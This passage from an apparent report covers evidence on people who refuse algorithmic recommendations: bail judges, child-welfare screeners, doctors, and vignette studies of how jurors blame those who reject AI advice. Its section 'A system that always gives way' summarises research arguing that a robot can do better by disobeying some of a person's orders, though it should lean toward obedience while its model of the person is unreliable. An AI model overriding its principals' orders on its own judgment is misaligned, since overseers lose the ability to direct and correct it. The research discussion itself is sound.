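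The result relies on extending the trend beyond the real judges, but only slightly, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Selective labels also make it hard for people to learn from their own refusals. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have behaved well, but may hear about a new crime after rejecting a recommendation to detain.

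### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and this was not simply luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that results in the first half predicted results in the second. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point higher than the algorithm's in the first half had a rate about 0.7 points higher in the second, on average.

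The better judges differed from the weaker ones mainly in how they used information the algorithm had not counted. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation did predict misconduct. The better judges did not refuse the algorithm's recommendations less often, and both groups made similar use of the facts it had already counted.

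Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. That case had almost no bearing on the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the accused. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A doctor makes the same mistake by avoiding a drug for two weeks because a colleague's patient died while taking it.

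In the researchers' survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to order supervision or addiction treatment, and less likely to demand cash bail. This makes their success harder to interpret, because if treatment prevents crime, some of them may have done well by reducing a defendant's risk rather than by predicting it more accurately. Similarly, a doctor who gives drug B and then watches the patient closely may bring the patient's risk below 10%.

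A judge who refuses a recommendation would find it hard to show that she belongs to the successful minority, even if she has 20 years' experience. In this city, years of experience, a law degree and a background as a prosecutor did not predict success. Only having worked in law enforcement clearly mattered, and it made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that minority. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify reliably who was better than the algorithm.

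### What the score leaves out

A judge may also refuse a recommendation because she cares about something the algorithm does not measure. If researchers count only new crimes, they may conclude that she predicted badly when she was pursuing a different aim. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The patient's dread of nerve pain is one such payoff.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a risk score that Virginia courts began using in the early 2000s to help sentence people for nonviolent crimes. The score was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to do so. It had no robust effect on reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time.

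Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges' refusals made things worse therefore depends on how much importance one gives to leniency for young people.

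But an aim the score leaves out is not always a good one. Judges in Virginia were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores. A person who defends a refusal by appealing to other values has to name those values, so that others can decide whether she was entitled to act on them.

Omitted payoffs are a smaller problem for the study of release before trial, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges in such settings are still reluctant to jail young people. Angelova and colleagues tested for such hidden aims by repeating their analysis within groups of defendants similar in age, race, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its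 cost to society, the figure was 91%. Hidden aims may explain some of the judges' poor results, but probably not most.

Other research supports a weaker conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used different bail data and assumed less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He also found that it would be an improvement to replace judges with an algorithm in the decisions where they err systematically, but that whether to replace them in every case depends on the policy one prefers.

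Whether people do better by refusing also depends on the quality of the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges' own decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool. The tool made more errors than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. A judge who refused those recommendations may well have made better decisions.

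### Screeners who rejected wrong scores

The best evidence that people can recognise a bad recommendation comes from a data error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave hotline staff a tool that scored each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff decided whether to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong information, often by replacing facts in a family's record with zeros.

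De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded when the tool displayed a wrong one. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They investigated high-risk families about equally often whatever score the tool displayed. Staff were also more willing to refuse when the tool wrongly told them to investigate. They declined to investigate 34% of all reports that needed a supervisor's approval to reject, and 43% of those flagged this way by mistake.

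Staff could do this because they heard the call and could look up the original records. Like the doctor who knew about the drug reaction, they had facts that the score didn't include. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and ask whether people who start later would do as well.

The study shows that staff noticed many errors, but it is weaker evidence that they were right about the families, because the corrected score is only an estimate of risk. When staff investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had chosen well, but nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families they did not investigate. Staff also investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had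 wrongly marked as high-risk, so they corrected only some of its mistakes by refusing.

### Doctors who depart from advice

The medical evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of doctors who departed from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have a strong reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so some of these refusals may reflect expertise.

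Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that seeing an AI system's predictions did not make radiologists more likely, on average, to reach the right decision unless they also had information about the patient's circumstances. An accurate system can therefore fail to improve a doctor's decisions because she rejects good advice or accepts bad advice. The average combines both errors, so we cannot tell from it whether refusing was the mistake.

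Evidence about guidelines also applies only imperfectly to AI recommendations. A guideline covers broad groups of patients, so a doctor will often know something relevant that it omits. When a system reads the patient's whole record, the doctor has fewer such facts to add, so her refusals might do worse than refusals of a guideline.

### A system that always gives way

Some systems can act as well as advise, and their designers have to decide what happens when a person disagrees. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, imagine a robot that takes orders from a person. The robot tries to serve the person's preferences, but only she knows what they are, and she sometimes gives an order that does not serve them. The robot can obey every order. Alternatively, it can use her past orders to estimate what she wants, and then do whatever would best achieve it.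 The advantage of the second policy is:

Δ = E[R(s, a) − R(s, o)]

Here s is the situation, o is the person's order, a is the action the robot takes, R is the value of the result to the person, and E is the average. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of 0, because a always equals o.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than always obeying her. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying some of her orders, although it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable.

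The proof assumes that the robot's list of things she might care about is complete. When Milli and colleagues removed items from the list in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed. A system that counts only survival has this problem with the two drugs because it cannot represent a dread of nerve pain, so it can only treat the refusal of drug A as a mistake.

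Suppose doctors refuse drug A for 100 patients and choose drug B instead. With drug A, 94% of patients survive but are left in pain. With drug B, 90% survive without pain. The hospital can either accept all the refusals or give everyone drug A anyway. Count a life without pain as 1. Forty of the patients dread the pain and value life with it at 0.9, so drug A is worth 0.846 to them and drug B 0.90, and each of their refusals gains 0.054. The other 60 hardly mind the pain and value life with it at 0.99, so each of their refusals loses about 0.031. Accepting all 100 refusals gains about 0.3. If only 20 of the patients dreaded the pain, accepting all the refusals would lose about 1.4. A system that counted only survival would calculate a loss of 4 in both cases.

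Accepting every refusal therefore makes results worse when people make mistakes and better when the system has the wrong objective. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the harm from people's mistakes. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether each order can be explained as an attempt to get something on its list of things people might want. If orders often can't be explained this way, the list is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers also found that unnecessary items on the list do much less harm than missing ones. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

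The model fits a patient who refuses for himself better than a doctor who refuses for him, because it assumes that the person giving the orders knows what matters. If the doctor has never asked her patient about his pain, her refusal may reveal only her own preferences, and a system that learned from it could learn those instead of the patient's.

### Testing refusals directly

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rate on reoffending was not significantly different from that in cases where they didn't see it. The trial randomised whether judges saw the score, not whether they followed it, so it cannot show whether their refusals did harm. They may have rejected good recommendations, or the recommendations may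 have added little.

To answer that question, researchers would have to randomise whether a refusal takes effect. In a hospital, each doctor could see the recommendation and record her choice. When the two differed, a computer would randomly assign the patient to the doctor's choice or the recommended drug. The two groups of patients would then be alike, which would remove the problem of selective labels. The hospital, doctors and patients would also have to agree beforehand on what to measure, including survival, nerve pain and how much each patient minds it. Otherwise, either side could dismiss the result by pointing to something the trial hadn't measured.

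Such a trial would have to be large. If 6% of patients died on the recommended drug and 10% on the doctors' choice, researchers would need about 1,440 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors disagreed with one recommendation in ten, the trial would need about 14,400 patients.

The trial also could not include every refusal. No doctor should give drug A to a patient she knows has reacted badly to it, so the rules would have to exempt refusals based on a specific, documented danger. Those may be the refusals most likely to save lives. A hospital could study them using the bail study's method. If a rota assigned patients to doctors almost at random, researchers could compare the patients of doctors who often refuse with those of doctors who rarely do.

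Even a large trial would show little about any one doctor. If she refused 30 times, about three of her patients would die, compared with about two if she had followed the recommendations, and chance could easily produce that difference. Combining many doctors' refusals and grouping them by stated reason, such as "the patient looks frail", would be more informative.

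## How jurors, bystanders and users assign blame

A juror judging a doctor who refused an automated recommendation hears about one patient, not many similar cases. Researchers study such judgements with vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and rate the people in it. Each group reads a version with one or two details changed. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, those details are probably the reason.

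### Rejecting a recommended dose

Some legal scholars feared that negligence law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI systems, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors also favour standard care. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harmed her.

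Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. Doctors who accepted the standard recommendation averaged 5.77, and those who rejected it averaged 3.87.

That gap of 1.90 points overstates the penalty for refusing, because the doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one. Sorting the averages by the dose she gave separates the two effects:

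| | Followed the system | Refused | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Gave the unusual dose | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Difference | 0.68 | 0.68 | |

Refusing the recommendation lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the unusual dose lowered it by 0.68 points whether or not the system had recommended it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both whether the doctor followed the system and whether she gave the standard dose. The ratings for each version clustered around a single peak, which suggests that the averages don't hide one group that always sides with the system and another that always sides with standard care. In addition, 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint for importance.

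When the system recommended the unusual dose, the two considerations conflicted. Accepting the recommendation scored 5.09, and rejecting it in favour of the standard dose scored 4.55. The difference was less than half a standard deviation, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as practically equal, but it was statistically significant and favoured the doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the system's advice. These participants' scores therefore do not support the legal scholars' fear.

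The doctor who gave drug B can expect the harshest judgement if drug A is also the standard treatment, because she went against both the advice and normal practice. If most doctors still give drug B, her position is more like that of the doctor who rejected the unusual dose.

### The same story three years later

All three researchers took part in a replication, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). It used the same story with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, after exclusions. The physicians' views matter because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. American jurors, by contrast, have to choose between experts hired by each side.

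| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gap between the first two rows | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

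(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", which is impossible on a scale that ends at 7. The confidence intervals in the same article imply an average of about 6.06, so the extra zero is almost certainly a misprint.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation. The German physicians were on average 0.67 points more lenient than the American adults, and rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. However, they came from only four academic hospitals and may have less experience with malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

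The American gap shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.65 to 2.15 for the first survey and 0.45 to 0.97 for the second. Most of the change came from more favorable ratings of refusal. The rating for rejecting the standard dose rose by 0.87, while the rating for accepting it fell by 0.32.

Two surveys cannot establish whether Americans have become more tolerant of doctors who disagree with AI. The surveys used different recruitment companies and balanced their samples on different characteristics. The first excluded about a third of the people who finished it, and the second excluded nearly half of those who took part. Any of these differences could have changed the size of the gap. The replication appeared in September 2026, but its American data are from 2023, so neither survey shows what people think now.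 Researchers would need to repeat the same survey several times to measure a trend.

Tobia and colleagues had predicted that pressure to accept recommendations would grow as AI became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. The smaller gap does not support that prediction, but for the same reasons it does not refute it. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the original findings. Americans did rank the four decisions in the same order, but they did not place them the same distance apart.

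### When the system saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to decide whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality on a scan. This is closer to a verdict than a rating on a seven-point scale. In one case in the experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the abnormality was a brain bleed that left the patient with permanent damage. In the other, it was lung cancer, and the patient died.

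Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes the five versions of each case. One did not mention AI. In the others, an AI system either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI system | Just over 56% |
| The system also missed the bleed | 50% |
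| The system also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The system flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The flag therefore raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with having no system, while a system that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered it by only about 6. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the system had flagged the cancer, again more than when the system and the radiologist agreed.

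Some of the extra blame is fair, because a flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again that she wouldn't otherwise have. But how strong that reason is depends on how often flags are false. Suppose a system examines 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a bleed, and flags 45 of those and 95 of the others. About two thirds of its 140 flags are wrong, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right. A juror who assumes that flags are nearly always correct will blame her more than she deserves.

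The same system clears the other 860 scans and is wrong about only five of them. The share of cleared scans that contain an abnormality is called the false omission rate. Participants learned this rate in the third version of the brain-bleed case, and learning it reduced support for the patient from half to a third. That reaction makes sense if the rate was low, because a bleed that such a system misses is probably hard to see. If the rate was high, the system's miss is weak evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

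Bernstein has a simpler explanation. He thinks many people assume AI "gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. Bettelheim also reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the system's errors. If Bernstein is right, a court that hears only that the system flagged the scan gets a misleading picture, and the radiologist's lawyer should be able to correct it.

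Both cases concern a missed illness. Neither includes a radiologist who trusts a false flag and sends a healthy patient for a harmful operation, so the experiment shows how people judge one kind of mistake and not how they would compare it with the other. (Radiologists who worry about juries could protect themselves by ordering extra scans.)

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist reaches her conclusion affects how people judge it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health* (2026), describes the experiment. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The system correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse.

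In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the system's result. In the other, she read it first without the system and then again with its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the 142 people given the first version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) given the second.

The flag, the refusal and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants must have been responding to how the radiologist made her decision. This fits the view that a refusal is blameworthy only if it is unreasonable. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading result was close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI. Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

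It is not clear whether the procedure helped because the radiologist looked at the scan twice or because she formed an opinion before the system could influence her. A third version, in which she saw the flag during both looks, would separate the two explanations. The difference matters to a hospital because writing down a first impression takes seconds, while a second careful look may take minutes that radiologists do not have.

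Jurors could also give a second reading too much credit. A radiologist who has already written "no bleed" may glance at the scan again only to confirm her finding, and then she has done little more than a radiologist who read it once. AJMC reports that the researchers told participants the duty of care requires the skill and care that radiologists ordinarily use. If most radiologists read each scan once, a single reading is not a breach by that standard, even if a double reading would be much better.

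### Drivers who overrule the car

The medical experiments don't show whether people object to the mistake itself or to a person overruling a machine. Testing this requires comparing the person with a machine that makes the same mistake. Awad, Levine et al. (2020) did this with stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, the backup driver can take over, and either can be a person or a machine.

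In some stories, the main driver is on course to avoid a pedestrian, but the backup driver swerves and kills the pedestrian. When the main driver is a machine and the backup driver is a person, the person has refused a correct automated decision. In the first study, 786 participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale. They rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher than the driver who didn't, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. Participants blamed the human backup driver for killing the pedestrian, and did not seem to add blame for overruling a machine.

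The mistake mattered much less in a later study, in which the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Choosing the worse option raised a driver's rating by about 12 points.

In other stories, the main driver is heading straight for the pedestrian and the backup driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in these cases, whichever was the main driver. As main driver, the machine also scored lower when the backup driver was a person (57) than when it was another machine (68). A doctor who accepts a bad recommendation is in a similar position to the person in the car. She cannot count on the system to take most of the blame, even though the chemotherapy experiments suggest that people would judge her more kindly than if she had refused a good recommendation.

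People seem to blame a person who has the power to overrule a machine, even when she can hardly use it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver was less aware of the road and less able to step in, sometimes only because her mind had wandered, but still held her mainly responsible. Other studies cited in the article found that people shift responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking control. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict this pattern. Jurors may likewise blame a doctor who had one minute to decide, even if they accept that she was rushed.

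However, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, regardless of how difficult the situation was. The lower blame for machines in the two-driver stories may therefore depend on there being a person to share it.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who also heavily blamed both the developers and the users of AI systems when the systems' decisions caused harm. Simple explanations of the decisions did not change how much participants blamed anyone, except that plainly discriminatory explanations increased the blame for developers and users. Observers may therefore not excuse a doctor more readily for refusing a recommendation when the screen gave her no reasons, though people who think designers should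 bear the loss hold that she has more excuse. However, in these studies the system made the decision and nobody refused its advice. In medicine, people consistently see physicians as more liable than the companies that sell AI systems or the hospitals that adopt them, according to Johns Hopkins University researchers cited by Bettelheim.

### How responsible users feel

People who work with these systems also judge their own responsibility. In the factory-inspection experiments, students felt more responsible when their own judgement contributed more to the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system takes options away.

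Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example because of bad weather. For each one, they had seven seconds to choose from six actions. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

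Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The number of actions made no significant difference as long as there were at least two. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the system's responsibility differed significantly only between those with one action and those with six.

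Participants offered only one action could refuse it, but refusing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. A doctor is in a similar position if she can only approve drug A or leave a dying patient untreated. She has the authority to refuse, but she may feel little responsibility for what drug A does. If she can also give drug B, the experiment suggests she will feel responsible for the result.

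Although the system removed only bad options in the first nine videos, only participants with a single action made better decisions than those with all six. Restricting choices to one action improved safety, but it was also the point at which people stopped feeling responsible.

Participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one because they believed they had a real choice, but no action could have prevented the drone's final crash. The experiment also used people without expertise in a simulation with no real consequences, so a doctor whose patient has died may not feel less responsible just because her screen showed only one drug.

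### Knowing that the system was right

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to think it was easier to foresee than it was. It differs from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured, but a juror could show both. She might think the doctor should have known the patient would die on drug B, and also rate the doctor's decision as worse because the patient died.

Hindsight could easily have affected participants' judgments in the medical experiments. As Tobia and colleagues point out, whenever the doctor in the chemotherapy story rejected a recommendation, the recommendation was correct. The brain scan that the radiologist misread did show a bleed. Participants judged the doctors' refusals with this knowledge, which the doctors lacked at the time.

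Hindsight should also increase the blame on a doctor who accepts bad advice, since readers know the advice was wrong. It probably increases the blame more for a doctor who refuses good advice, because she saw the right answer and rejected it, while the doctor who accepted bad advice was not shown the right answer. This explanation is an inference from the design of these experiments, none of which tested it.

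To test how knowing the result affects people's judgement, researchers could have three groups read about the same refusal. The first would learn nothing about the result, the second would learn that the patient died, and the third would also learn that the recommended drug would have saved him. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the death, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of knowing that the system was right. Without such a comparison, the experiments measure how people judge refusals they already know were mistaken.

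The medical experiments also didn't vary the doctor's reason for refusing. If only an unreasonable refusal is blameworthy, a doctor who refused because of an earlier drug reaction should get a much higher rating than one who refused out of habit. Almost equal ratings would suggest that people were blaming refusal itself. If the ratings were very different, the gap of 1.90 points might mostly reflect what participants assumed about the doctor's reasons.

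Even a perfect experiment would show only whom people blame, and most people could be wrong about who deserves it. If everyone overlooks luck, control and the system's false alarms, their agreement does not make the doctor blameworthy. Popular judgements matter more directly in law than in ethics. An American jury's decision on whether a doctor took reasonable care settles the question for that case, unless a court overturns it.

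### What real verdicts would add

Bettelheim cites experts who say few legal precedents address how AI affects malpractice liability in fields like radiology. Real trials would test several things the experiments leave out.

In a trial, the two sides can dispute causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the patient's deterioration, so they had to judge only whether the decision was reasonable. In the case of the two drugs, the family might be unable to show that the refusal more likely than not caused the death, and the doctor could then win even if the jury thought the decision careless. Experts for each side would also argue about the system's reliability, and jurors might routinely learn its error rates.

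Jurors also decide together. Suppose a court drew juries of 12 at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment. A majority would favour the patient before discussion on about 39% of juries if the system had also missed the bleed, 56% if there was no system, and 92% if the system had flagged it. If the larger side usually wins after discussion, the flag would affect verdicts much more than it affected individual opinions. But discussion might also reduce the flag's effect, for example if a juror pointed out that most flags are false.

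Jurors may also respond to the consequences of a verdict. Where the law sets a threshold of fault, a small change in how jurors divide the blame can determine whether the victim wins. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied this in cases of harm from generative AI. Among mock jurors applying a stated legal rule, only 10 of 258 sets of answers moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 where jurors did not know the threshold. Jurors who know the consequences may therefore answer much as participants in a vignette experiment do. However, none of these cases involved a person who refused a recommendation.

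Verdicts would have their own weaknesses as evidence. Refusals that save patients don't lead to lawsuits, and only a fraction of malpractice lawsuits reach a jury, so the cases that do may not be typical. A single verdict cannot show how the same jury would have decided if the hospital had not had the system. To find out, researchers could take the evidence from a real trial, including the experts' testimony and the doctor's reason for refusing, and present it to many mock juries, varying only the system's recommendation.

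## How workplace rules, software and law allocate the loss

A hospital partly settles who is to blame for a patient's death before anyone asks. It chooses which drug the software selects by default, who has to explain a decision, whose approval a doctor needs, and which decisions are recorded. These choices determine whose mistakes are easy to find afterwards.

### What goes on file

Suppose the software orders drug A unless the doctor changes the order. Accepting takes no effort, while refusing takes several clicks, each stored with her name and the time. If she switches the patient to drug B and he dies, the file contains a record that she deliberately changed the order. If he dies on drug A because she overlooked his earlier reaction to it, the file contains only a routine order, and she can say she did what the hospital expected. A default therefore leaves the person who refuses it open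 to blame. Whoever set a wrong default should also be open to blame, but the order doesn't include that person's name.

Suppose the doctor must type a reason for refusing the recommendation, but not for accepting it. This helps the doctor who noticed the reaction, because a note written before the patient died is better evidence than her memory afterwards. It also exposes the doctor who gave drug B out of habit, who has no honest reason to type. But a third doctor who is just as careless never has to write anything if she accepts the recommendation, which seems unfair. She might give drug A out of habit to a patient whose reaction is described in a letter she has not read.

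When a hospital requires a colleague to approve a request to refuse a recommendation, that colleague shares responsibility for the refusal, so he has a reason to turn down the request when he is unsure. If he turns it down and the recommendation was wrong, he should answer for that too, but he will do so only if the hospital keeps a record of the requests he turned down. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject a high score, but not to act on one. The European Union's AI Act does the reverse for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so they share responsibility for accepting it.

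A log of refusals can be used as evidence against either the doctor or the system's developer. If managers read only the entry for a patient who died, they have evidence against the doctor. If they read a year's entries together, they may find that twenty doctors refused the same recommended drug for the same reason, which is evidence against the system. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests that employers count the refusals over six months. If there are none, either the system has been right every time or staff have no real authority to refuse.

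Other counts are harder to interpret. The same article cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, accepts that the officers may have had good reason to trust it, but questions how much independent judgement remains. Death rates can also mislead, because doctors may refuse recommendations mainly in difficult cases. Patients could then die more often after refusals even if every refusal was right.

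Frequent alerts leave workers open to blame when they dismiss one that turns out to be real. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from central monitoring systems are false, yet hospital policy requires nurses to check them all, according to DistilINFO. A nurse who gets more alerts than she has time to check will skip some, and each time she does, she breaches the policy. If a skipped alert was real, the developer can say that its system gave a warning, and the hospital can say that its policy required her to check. The hospital has put the nurse in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

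### The self-protecting doctor

Each of these devices changes what a mistake costs the person who makes it. Let p be the doctor's confidence that the system is wrong, R the penalty she faces for wrongly refusing, and C the penalty for wrongly complying. If she refuses, she expects a penalty of (1 − p)R. If she complies, she expects pC. A doctor who wants only to protect herself will therefore refuse only if:

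p > R / (R + C)

If the penalties for wrongly refusing and wrongly following a recommendation are equal, a worker who wants to minimize her expected penalty refuses when she is more than 50% confident that the system is wrong. If the penalty for wrongly refusing is three times as large, she needs to be more than 75% confident.

If a mistake in either direction would be equally bad for the patient, he is better off if the doctor refuses whenever p is above 50%. When p is between 50% and 75%, the doctor facing unequal penalties complies even though she thinks the system is probably wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 such patients, and her expected penalty for each decision if C is 1 and R is 3.

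| Her confidence that the system is wrong | Patients harmed if she refuses | Patients harmed if she complies | Her penalty for refusing | Her penalty for complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 450 | 550 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 400 | 600 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 300 | 700 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 250 | 750 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When she is 70% confident that the recommendation is wrong, complying is still safer for her, even though it harms 400 more patients per 1,000 than refusing. If her confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 75%, complying would harm an average of 250 more patients per 1,000.

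The penalties also change how much evidence she needs to refuse. When a system is right 90% of the time, a doctor acting for the patient needs evidence that favours the other answer by more than 9 to 1. If R is three times C, a doctor protecting herself needs more than 27 to 1. She would follow the system even when the evidence against it is 18 to 1, which makes it twice as likely to be wrong as right.

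A hospital can unintentionally penalize wrong refusals more than wrong acceptances. If it punishes both equally but discovers 90% of wrong refusals and only 30% of wrong acceptances, the expected penalty for a wrong refusal is three times as large. Paperwork also discourages refusal. Suppose a clinician expects a penalty of R for a wrong refusal and C for a wrong acceptance, and every refusal, even a correct one, requires forms and telephone calls that are as burdensome as a penalty of k. Refusing is then better for the clinician only if the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds (R + k) / (R + C). If R and C are both 10 and k is 2, the paperwork raises this threshold from 50% to 60%.

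Equal penalties for wrongly refusing and wrongly complying can lead a doctor to choose the riskier drug. When the doctor suspected an earlier reaction to drug A, drug B was safer for the patient if the chance that the reaction had happened was above about 29%. Penalties in the ratio of 4 for wrongly refusing to 10 for wrongly complying would give her the same threshold, because they match the points of risk that each mistake adds. With equal penalties, a doctor who was 40% sure of the reaction would give drug A, at an average risk of death of 11.6%, instead of drug B at 10%, and 16 more of every 1,000 such patients would die.

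Penalties can also push too far the other way. If C were three times R and either mistake would harm the patient equally, the doctor would refuse advice once she saw more than a 25% chance that it was wrong, even if it was probably right. Most doctors also care about their patients, so the formula shows which way the rules push a doctor but doesn't predict what any one doctor will do.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

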